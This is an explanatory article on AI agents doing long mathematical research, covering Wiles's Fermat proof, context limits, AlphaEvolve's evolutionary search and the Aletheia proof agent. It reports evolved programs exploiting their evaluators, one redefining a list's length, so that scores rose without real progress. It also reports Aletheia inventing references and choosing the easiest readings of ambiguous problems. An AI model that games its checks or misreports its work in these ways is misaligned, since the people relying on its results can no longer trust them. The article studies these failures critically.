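# AI agents sustaining long-horizon mathematical research projects

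## What a long mathematical research project demands

A long-horizon mathematical research project is an attempt to settle a mathematical question over weeks, months or years. Most approaches fail, partial results pile up, and the goal may change. Until recently only people did such projects, but in 2025 and 2026 companies and universities tried to have AI agents do them. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a code interpreter, and chooses its own next steps toward a goal. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a well-documented human project, is a good example of what the agents would have to manage.

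### Wiles's proof

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Nobody proved it for more than 350 years. In 1985 Gerhard Frey connected the claim to elliptic curves, a family of curves with cubic equations. A solution to Fermat's equation would yield an elliptic curve with very strange properties. The next year Kenneth Ribet proved that such a curve could not be modular, meaning that it could not correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. But a conjecture from the 1950s held that every elliptic curve is modular. Proving the conjecture, even just for the class of curves that includes Frey's, would therefore prove Fermat's Last Theorem too.

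In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995), Wiles dates the start of his work to the late summer of 1986, when he heard of Ribet's result. He spent several months on an approach through the prime 2 before he saw that the prime 3 would give him a starting point others had already proved. The turning point came in the spring of 1991, when he found a criterion in algebra, partly suggested by a paper that had struck him some years earlier. It reduced the main problem to bounding the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group. His own method for doing this introduced extra "auxiliary" primes, but it lacked a way to pass to a limit. In August 1991 he learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach that seemed ideal for this, so he put his own method aside and worked on extending Flach's.

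By the fall of 1992, Wiles believed that the extension worked. *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* records that he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on June 23, 1993, at the end of three talks in Cambridge.

Wiles's Princeton colleague Nick Katz spent that July and August checking the manuscript line by line. In the NOVA documentary *The Proof* (1997), Katz says he emailed Wiles a question nearly every day, and Wiles could not resolve one of them. Katz had also missed the problem that spring, when he attended a whole lecture course on the argument. In the fall Wiles accepted that his extension of Flach's method was incomplete. Peter Sarnak, another colleague, compares the repairs that followed to laying a carpet that is too big for the room, which pops up in one corner as soon as it lies flat in another. Richard Taylor, a former student, joined Wiles in January 1994. They tried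 to mend the argument, then tried a new one based on the prime 2, and by the end of August they were stuck.

In September Wiles took a last look at the failed extension, mainly to state precisely why it failed. On September 19 he saw how to supply the missing step in what he calls his "old abandoned approach", which he had dropped three years before. The repair depended on things he had picked up at different times. The idea of auxiliary primes came from his earlier work on another problem, and he had noticed the particular primes he needed in the fall of 1992, while working on the extension that later failed. The repair also drew on a result that Ehud de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference. In early 1994 Henri Darmon had encouraged him to present part of the older argument, and while lecturing on it Wiles switched to the right primes "almost unconsciously", still with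 no thought of reviving the old approach.

### Judgement, execution and the state of the project

A useful way to take such a history apart comes from computer scientists who ran an AI system for five weeks on an open problem in 2026. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, describe long research as a cycle. At any moment a project has a research state: its current goals, the claims it has proved and those it only conjectures, the evidence, the approaches that failed, and the gaps still open. Research judgement uses that state to choose the next action, which may be to prove a lemma, look for a counterexample, compare several failures or change the target. Technical execution carries the action out. Someone then has to work the results back into the state, and the cycle starts again. (Their own system was far better at execution than at the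 other two.)

Wiles needed all three, and at some point he fell short in each. In August 1991 he judged that he should drop his own method for Flach's construction. The decision was reasonable, since the construction offered exactly the kind of bound he wanted, but it probably delayed him. For months after the gap appeared, he still believed Flach's approach was right, and no calculation could have shown him otherwise. Sarnak, who compared the repair to fitting an oversized carpet in a room, says Wiles was not able to decide whether it would fit. Choosing the problem had also required judgement. In the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat*, Wiles explains that as a researcher he had set Fermat aside because one could spend years on it and get nowhere. Ribet's theorem changed that, because partial results about modular curves would be worth having even if he never completed the proof.

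The gap was a failure of execution, because one step did not do what Wiles claimed it did. It was also an error in the research state. From the fall of 1992 to the fall of 1993, the state listed an open problem as proved, and Wiles planned everything else around it. The project survived because the state also included material that seemed to have no further use, including a discarded method and a class of primes that had turned up during work on something else.

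Mathematicians and educators had described much of this before anyone tried to automate it. George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) divides problem solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back on it, and offers general strategies such as trying special cases. Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) reports the standard criticism that these strategies are easy to recognise when someone else uses them but hard to apply from Pólya's descriptions. For example, the pattern in the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … is clear from the first few totals, 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24. But if the problem is to find how the roots of two polynomials with the same coefficients in opposite order are related, going through degrees 1, 2, 3 in turn can lead nowhere useful, and the special cases that help are polynomials that factor easily. "Try special cases" covers both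 approaches but doesn't specify which to use.

Schoenfeld emphasises control, the habit of checking how the work is going and changing course when it goes badly. SERC, a science-education centre at Carleton College, reproduces his example of a mathematician who thought of many approaches to a problem that could have led nowhere, dropped each when it stopped producing progress, and solved the problem, while the vast majority of students did not. This kind of research judgement is harder over several years than over an hour, because the evidence that an approach has stopped producing progress is spread across work that nobody has looked at for months.

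Imre Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), adds that the goal can change during the work. In his account, a counterexample often leads mathematicians to revise the theorem or its definitions instead of giving up. Published papers leave most of this out and present the final statement as though it had been the goal from the start.

William Thurston's view of mathematics is the most difficult one for AI. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argues that mathematicians produce human understanding, of which theorems are only a part, and that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of a community, supported by written documents. One of his examples is Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Thurston wrote this in October 1993, weeks before Wiles told colleagues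 about a gap in the proof, so the experts were right about the theorem but wrong about that version of the proof. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) applies the same view to machines. If a computer had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

### What a language model can keep in view

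A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, including what it is writing. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for current Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages.

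A context window of about a million tokens would hold Wiles's 109-page paper many times over, but not the work behind it. The reasoning model that Li and colleagues used went through about 152 million tokens in five weeks, some 150 times what such a window can hold. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a further problem, "context rot", in which a model gets worse at recalling what is in the window as the window fills up.

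A long project therefore has to run as a series of sessions, each a bounded stretch of agent work that starts from a fresh context and whatever records the agent receives. Anthropic, quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, says each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, has to make up for this. It starts the models, gives them tools and files, and passes results from one to the next.

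Anthropic lists several ways for a harness to work around a limited context window. In compaction, a model summarises a context that is nearly full and continues from the summary. An agent can write notes to files and read them later. It can also start subagents, which each do one part of the work in a clean context. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

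All of these discard text, and the choice of what to discard has to be made before anyone knows what the project will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes this point about agents in general, and proposes keeping a complete log outside the context window that an agent can go back to. That helps, but an agent that has read only the summary still needs a reason to check the log. A summary of Wiles's project from the end of 1991 could fairly have included the entry "Auxiliary primes: superseded by Flach's method". An agent starting from that summary in September 1994 would have had little reason to reopen the approach that worked. Wiles remembered the old method and had a sense of where it had got stuck. If Thurston is right that documents are the lesser part of mathematical knowledge, an agent starts every session with only that part.

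Execution is easier to support, because computers can often check it. An evaluator is a program that scores or checks a candidate answer, for instance by counting the points in an arrangement that satisfy some condition. The strictest check for proofs comes from Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that verifies every step. Rewriting an argument so that Lean can check it is called formalization. Anthropic, announcing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents wrote in 2026, explains that formalization takes a great deal of work because human authors skip steps that seem obvious and rely on centuries of published results, only a tiny fraction of which exists in formal language. An attempt to formalize the argument of June 1993 would have stopped at the gap. But Wiles could not have used Lean to decide whether to keep repairing Flach's method or return to his own, and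 nobody has an evaluator for that kind of decision.

### Three kinds of long work

People call AI work on mathematics "long" for at least three reasons, and reports of how many hours or tokens a system used rarely distinguish between them. The three invented cases below illustrate the difference with an old question: which odd numbers are the sum of a prime and a power of two? For example, 7 is 5 + 2, and 21 is 19 + 2.

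A single chain of reasoning can be long. Suppose someone asks a model, in one request, for every odd number from 3 to 999 that is not the sum of a prime and a power of 2. The model subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from each number, tests whether each result is prime, and gives its list after 80,000 tokens. Later steps may well depend on earlier ones, and the model may go back and correct itself. But the task is fixed from the start, all the work stays within one context window, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cap a single response at about 128,000 tokens.

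A search can also be long because it consists of many parallel attempts. A harness gives 2,000 copies of a model the task of finding as many consecutive odd numbers as possible that are not such sums. Each copy works for an hour, then an evaluator checks the answers and the harness keeps the best one. The attempts add up to 83 days of machine time, but the winning one takes only an hour and would produce the same answer without the other 1,999.

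In cumulative work, later steps use earlier results and earlier failures. Suppose that agents set out to prove that every odd number above 1 is a prime plus a power of two. The first session checks the numbers up to 125 and finds no exception. Several sessions then try to prove the claim and fail. A later one extends the computation and finds that 127 breaks it: subtracting 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 leaves 126, 125, 123, 119, 111, 95 and 63, and none of these is prime. If the notes still say "true in all cases checked", the next session will go back to looking for a proof. Suppose instead that they list each exception together with the small factors that spoiled it. After some dozens of exceptions an agent notices that the same few factors keep coming back, drops the original goal, and sets out to prove that there are infinitely many exceptions. The proof chooses a sequence of odd numbers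 so that, whichever power of two one subtracts, one of six fixed primes divides the remainder. (The mathematics is real. Paul Erdős proved this in 1950.)

Only work of this last kind is a research project in the full sense. It needs someone to decide that the goal has changed, and records good enough to show why. The other two kinds can still produce important mathematics, and a single run may mix all three, for example when parallel sessions write to a shared file that later sessions read. The following sections consider which kind of long work each system did. Running time and token counts can't determine this. A better test is whether the final result would have been the same if the early results and failures had been lost.

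## 2025: evolutionary search over programs

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that finds mathematical objects by having language models rewrite computer programs. In this method, called evolutionary program search, a model modifies programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting point for the next modifications. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Most of that effort is parallel search, although some later steps build on earlier ones.

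The method works only on questions whose answers a computer can score. Mathematics has many such questions, because mathematicians often want the largest, smallest or densest object of some kind, and a single better example beats the record.

### How the search works

FunSearch (2023), AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch needed millions of samples from small language models, while the new system evolves whole files with thousands of samples from stronger ones.

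Suppose someone wants a graph (a network of points and links) with 50 points, no triangles, no loops of four links, and as many links as possible. The usual computer method starts with a random graph, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps the changes that improve the score. It tends to get stuck on messy graphs that no single change can improve. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that generates the graph. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, suggest that searching among programs favours the right answers. The best graph for this problem is very regular and has a short description as code, which the messy ones may well lack.

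To start a run, a person writes a seed program and an evaluator. The seed program is a complete but possibly crude solution, with comments that mark which parts the system may change. The evaluator runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The person can also supply background, such as equations or whole papers.

The system then repeats one cycle. It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other past programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt that contains their code, their scores and a request for a new idea. A language model replies with edits, each quoting a passage of the parent program and giving its replacement. The harness applies the edits, the evaluator runs the new program, and the program goes into the database with its scores. Many cycles run at once. In the 2025 version, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced candidates at a high rate, and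 the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro added occasional better ones.

Selection happens when the system draws programs. If it always drew the top scorer, every program would soon be a variant of the same idea. The database therefore adapts two older techniques: MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of many types, and island models, which let several populations evolve mostly apart.

AlphaEvolve's result on multiplying 4 × 4 matrices drew the most attention. Strassen's 1969 method uses 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues count 15 mutations between the seed program and the one that succeeded.

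### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 in the plane, where six coins fit exactly around a seventh, and 12 in three dimensions. Nobody knows the value in 11 dimensions. Before AlphaEvolve, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and mathematicians had proved that no arrangement has more than 868.

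An evaluator that just counted spheres would be nearly useless here, because an arrangement of 593 that almost fits would score no better than a hopeless one. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and scored the overlap. A program outputs a direction for each sphere, and the evaluator places a sphere of radius 1 in that direction, with its centre at distance 2 from the origin. Whenever two centres are at a distance d of less than 2, the evaluator adds a penalty of 2 − d. The loss is the sum of all the penalties:

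L = Σ max(0, 2 − |xᵢ − xⱼ|), over all pairs of centres xᵢ and xⱼ.

A loss of zero means that the arrangement is valid. For example, if seven circles are spaced evenly around another in the plane, neighbouring centres are about 1.74 apart. Each of the seven neighbouring pairs adds about 0.26 to the loss, for a total of 1.85. Moving the circles changes the loss, but it can never reach zero because the kissing number in the plane is 6. With 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, the loss did fall almost to zero. Computer rounding kept it from being exactly zero, but once it was below about 10⁻²⁰, a short mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement exists close by.

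The kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. AlphaEvolve did not lower the upper bound of 868, and the team could not use it to do so, because that requires a proof about every possible arrangement.

The evolved programs usually searched for an arrangement rather than writing one down directly. The team had the models write them this way because one request to a language model takes far more computation than checking one arrangement. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may try millions of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode. Programs that make large changes tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later.

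Another problem was to find a non-negative function f for which the graph of g(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx is as close as possible to a flat-topped block. The score is the integral of g² divided by the product of the integral of g and the maximum of g, and a perfect block would score 1. The best published score was 0.88922, and a quick AlphaEvolve run raised it to 0.8962. Two other researchers, Boyer and Li, then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient methods, which adjust all the values of f at once in the direction that improves the score fastest. When the team saw this result, they decided to run AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours its programs were using gradient methods too, and several hours later the score was 0.961. The first run had stopped far short of what the system could do, but this could not be seen from that run's scores.

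### Sixty-seven problems

The wider test began in January 2025, when Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University joined Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Wagner of DeepMind. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, they took up a new problem every day or two and had tried 67 by late May. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. These proportions depend on the choice of problems. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system improved on the best known result in about 20% of a set of more than 50 problems and matched it in about 75%.

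Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could perhaps have obtained any one of the results in a few months. He and his three collaborators got comparable results in a day or two each, in many fields outside their own. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. This kind of breadth is new, but it differs from a long project on one question.

Matching the best known result can also be less impressive than it seems. In some cases mathematicians had already proved that the result is the best possible. In others the model probably recalled the answer. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, AlphaEvolve almost immediately proposed the optimal function, a bell-shaped Gaussian, and Georgiev and colleagues think it recognized a famous formula.

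The table gives six of their results together with the main thing that people contributed to each.

| Problem | Best known value | AlphaEvolve | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | The overlap score |
| An autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | A tip about a Newton-type search method |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Working code for a known construction |
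| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, proved optimal | about 1.533 | Hints from a published construction |
| An uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 | The family of functions to search |
| A lower bound on how common primes are (higher is better) | 0.9926 | 0.938 | Very little, since the prompt hid the problem |

AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on the advice it was given. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to some n, and the aim is to use few integers. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the team showed it code for Singer difference sets, a standard construction. Just telling it that a result was possible could also help, though nobody can give that hint for an open problem. In one experiment, the team asked for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points. A set is Nikodym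 if every point of the plane has a line through it whose other points are all in the set. With no hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out roughly q log q points. When the prompt said that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more for large q, it immediately found sets that leave out some fraction of that number, and eventually the full number.

Georgiev and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Gómez-Serrano had the impression that encouragement such as "You can do this" also improved the results, but says he doesn't know why.

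The system did poorly on problems where the score didn't improve gradually toward a solution, and on those that needed a really new idea. On a problem about polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, its results were comparable to earlier ones up to about degree 40 and worse at higher degrees. The team also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture on the roots of polynomials, and found none. This is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true, because the search could have missed counterexamples that are hard to find.

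All the results in search mode are single objects of a fixed size. The program that found 593 spheres may be hard to read, and it may not help in 12 dimensions. The team therefore also tried a "generalizer mode", in which a program has to build an object for any size n and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but a program that does well at every tested size may contain a general rule that someone can prove. Surprisingly, programs were more likely to work for large n as well when the prompts showed earlier solutions only for small n.

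### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Selection depends only on the score, so it also favours programs that raise the score in unintended ways. This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which asked for a function with certain integrals. Their evaluator approximated the integrals numerically, and the search always ended up with a highly irregular function whose approximation errors produced impossibly high scores. For later problems they allowed only step functions with fixed steps, which prevented this. A similar error arose when an evaluator had to check that a function was positive everywhere but tested it only at sample points.

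Sometimes the exploit has nothing to do with mathematics. One mathematician interviewed by Bäuerle and colleagues found that an evolved program had defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. DeepMind added an agent that checks each new evaluator for known weaknesses before a run. It caught many common ones, but exploits still appeared often during runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

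A better evaluator takes longer to run. For one problem, the team had a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions, and only the slower one was reliable. An exploit that gives a small, believable improvement is more dangerous than one that gives an impossible score, because it is harder to notice. Most of these searches produce small improvements, so such an exploit can easily pass for a real result.

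### What the search remembers

AlphaEvolve's database stores programs, their scores and their output. The models can optionally write instructions for future prompts too, which the system evolves in a second database. This record lacks much of what a human research project keeps track of. The goal is defined in the evaluator, which the system can't change. There is no list of proved or conjectured claims, and no way to mark a pattern as worth proving. When an approach fails, the database records a low score but not whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug.

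Work in search mode is cumulative in the narrow sense that each program starts from the best object that earlier programs found. Losing the early results of a run would therefore do real damage. Losing only the failed programs would probably change little, because the prompts draw mainly on programs that scored well.

The best measurements come from open systems of the same type. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks, six of them mathematical, with 100 rounds per run. About 30% of all added lines of code were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds before. This share rose during the run in 118 of the 121 runs. Some repeats are surely harmless, since a line can be wrong in one version of a program and right in the next. But the rate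 was similar in all four systems, including one that writes down lessons in plain language, so keeping notes doesn't by itself stop the repetition.

On the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six steps from the seed. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to that program.

### Plateaus and loss of variety

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the typical run as a sudden large gain followed by a plateau. They took single programs from the middle of various runs and tuned only the numerical settings, using Bayesian optimization with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole evolutionary run. On one problem about spreading points in a triangle, the run reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. Much of the late progress on these tasks was therefore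 parameter tuning, which cheaper software can do. Tuning was also the most common kind of edit, though changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs and sent each one to a model ten more times. The replies almost never contained the original program, though they typically reached 76% of its score. The researchers conclude that the prompt matters more than the particular reply. That may be right, but 76% is a large shortfall on problems where records differ in the third or fourth decimal place.

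These runs were much shorter than AlphaEvolve's, so they can't show when AlphaEvolve's scores level off. But Bäuerle and colleagues report that most of its score curves rise quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Its users checked the curve every day or so to judge whether the latest gains were more than chance or rounding error.

There is less direct evidence on loss of variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, and they suspect that weaker models help by suggesting different things. When they looked for a counterexample to a conjecture of Borcea about polynomials, the search kept returning the same few families. They then penalized anything similar, but still found no counterexample. On the easy autocorrelation problem, many runs with a small model beat the published record for a few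 dollars, but the same model could not produce the most elaborate Nikodym sets.

Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). By then, other groups had built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that calls a model once per round, with no evolutionary database or islands. For $28, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known circle packings. On problems like this one, a capable model and a good evaluator seem to account for most of the performance, and some of the other machinery may be unnecessary.

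Other successors try to get more out of each failure. In the earlier systems one request to a model produces one candidate, and the model has no chance to run anything. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces this request with an agent that does its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. The agent in *The Little Scientist* (2026) has to predict why a change should help, and afterwards it sees which test cases went wrong. This comes at a price, because each step now needs the result of the last one and the search no longer splits easily among many machines. (Épi, a 2026 system that a later section covers, adds a memory to the search for constructions.)

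### Who changed the goals

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, point out that researchers seldom pursue one fixed objective from the outset. AlphaEvolve pursues a fixed objective during each run, so people have to make any change of goal between runs. Bäuerle and colleagues, who work at DeepMind and designed the interface, observed this for three months as eleven outside mathematicians started more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. One participant, whom they call representative, began with short runs and changed the set-up after each before letting a version run for days.

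In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few flat slices as possible. The score was the number of slices, so the search had nothing to guide it from six down to five. The mathematician suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is very different from cutting them all. DeepMind's team proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge. Choosing how to score missed edges meant deciding which near-misses were worth pursuing, and that required someone who understood the problem.

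A surprising result can also lead researchers to revise what they are trying to prove. Georgiev and colleagues studied a two-constant inequality for polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and they thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make it true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all other pairs, but the polynomials it found left some of those pairs possible. When they examined the polynomials, they saw that their own analysis had not fully used the condition that the roots add up to zero. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang proved after the paper came out.

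In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin and four colleagues wanted to maximise the d-invariant, which measures the complexity of certain sets of permutations. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve ran overnight and returned about 50 lines of code that scored well on the d-invariant, the only quantity it was measuring. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrinks to about five lines when the number of permuted items is a power of two. The group studied that case and found that the sets form enormous hypercubes, a structure that nobody had asked about.

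Tao describes a more routine use in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year. He can use the system to quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples or confirm a guess about the extreme case, which gives him better intuition when he then looks for a proof.

In one case AI systems also supplied the proof. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, there are p³ points, and the question is how few of them a Kakeya set needs. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored each program on many primes. One program built sets with at most

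p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 13 that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms but left an unspecified multiple of p after them.

A good score on the tested primes does not prove that the program works for other primes. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived a formula for the size of the sets and a proof. They checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes, then used AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, to translate the proof into Lean. This worked because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed.

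In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found a construction and Deep Think wrote a proof, but the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with actual sizes, so the team checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The team used simpler surfaces instead, added their own probabilistic argument, and obtained smaller sets than any previously known. Tao wrote up the proof in a separate paper.

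## Late 2025 to spring 2026: agents that draft, check and revise proofs

AlphaEvolve could improve an arrangement of spheres because a program measured how much the spheres overlapped. Proofs have no comparable measure, since a proof with one wrong step may need a small repair or may be worthless, and no simple calculation can determine which. From late 2025, several groups replaced the numerical score with criticism. One model call drafts a proof, another looks for errors, and a third revises the draft. The loop repeats until the checker finds no errors, or until the system reaches a limit and returns no answer.

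### How Aletheia works

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with three subagents, a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, all built on Gemini Deep Think. The subagents write ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean, so only a language model checks their work within the loop.

Feng and colleagues observed that a model can often find errors in its own proof once the finished proof is separated from the reasoning that produced it. They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a confident guess, and a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

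On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia declined to answer more than 40% of the problems, but more than 82% of the solutions it did return were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable, because checking a wrong proof takes an expert's time.

The loop can also get stuck. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a similar author-critic pair that often kept trying to patch one issue in a proof without getting closer to a complete solution. Running several pairs in parallel might help, but it would cost much more.

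Unlike most competition problems, research also depends on published results. Without internet access, the model often invented references. Asked about a knot, it based its proof on a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist. Training the model extensively to use a search engine removed most of the invented papers, though simply giving it one was not enough. The remaining errors were harder to spot. In one answer, the model attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a real work by Galambos that doesn't contain it. Letting the model run Python code made little difference, apparently because it already made few calculation errors.

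Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think without the Aletheia loop on 30 olympiad-style problems, once per problem at each level of computation. Accuracy rose as they increased the computation by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. By January 2026 a newer version needed about a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. Accuracy followed a similar curve on the PhD-level exercises, but was much lower. Mathematicians who examined the answers found mistakes too often for the longer arguments that research needs, and the team concluded that more computation alone would not be enough. Aletheia, using the same underlying model, did better than Deep Think at every level of computation they tried.

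### A paper with no human mathematics in it

The clearest success was a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had worked out some examples but did not know how to find all of them. They put one family, whose answer they knew, into an internal benchmark, and at first no model could solve it. The version of Deep Think that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad eventually did, and the three preferred its proof to their own and used it in their paper.

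This encouraged the team to ask Aletheia for the general case. In the exchange, which Feng and colleagues published, a person asked for the eigenweights of groups of type A, then type C, then type D, which are standard families of symmetry groups. Aletheia solved each case correctly. Its methods came from algebraic combinatorics, where the three mathematicians had not thought to look, and its solutions for types C and D adapted the tools used for type A.

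"Without human intervention" here means that Aletheia produced all the mathematics. People posed the questions, and they wrote the final text because they believe only a human author can take responsibility for a paper's contents. The team considers the result publishable but not a major advance. The paper came out of a wider test on research-level problems, and Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of them.

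Another project reversed the usual division of labour between mathematicians and AI. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wanted to prove an inequality about networks in which two kinds of particles interact. Aletheia supplied an outline with the main ideas and several key lemmas, and Lee and Seo worked out the details. For some parts, they kept only Aletheia's statement and found their own proof.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

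Successes like these don't reveal how often the system fails. For that the team ran Aletheia from December 2 to 9, 2025, on all 700 problems then marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's online database of questions by Paul Erdős. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 answers got past the Verifier. Human graders set aside 12 as ambiguous and sorted the other 200:

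| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that the Verifier accepted were wrong. This is a far higher error rate than on the exercises, though the team used an older model here. The answers in the middle row often solved a trivial version of the problem. Feng and colleagues note that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if no expert would read it that way. Sometimes the error was in the source. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved the statement as Erdős had published it, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem.

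Most of the 13 good answers were not new. For five, Aletheia had found a published solution. For four more, it produced its own proof, but people later found that the problem had already been solved. That leaves four new results, two of which settle only part of a problem. The count of new results had once been nine, and the first version of the study still listed five. The count fell because people found earlier solutions in the literature, not because of errors in the proofs. Searching for earlier solutions and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than any other part of the study.

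Many of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They found no direct copying in Aletheia's logs, but this check can't rule out that the model reproduced arguments it had absorbed in training.

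In their experts' opinion, none of the new solutions would make a research paper by itself. The best was problem 1051, which asks whether the sums of certain rapidly converging series are always irrational. Other systems had similar results at the time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, as open but minor and within reach of known methods. (Later tests, among them *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gave each system a fixed budget, and a later section covers them.)

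### First Proof

As in most tests of this kind, nobody could be sure that the answers in the Erdős study weren't already in print. Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *First Proof* by using ten questions they had just answered themselves. They published the questions on February 5, 2026, and kept their proofs encrypted until February 13. Each proof was about five pages or less. Most of the questions were lemmas, which mathematicians prove as steps toward a larger theorem.

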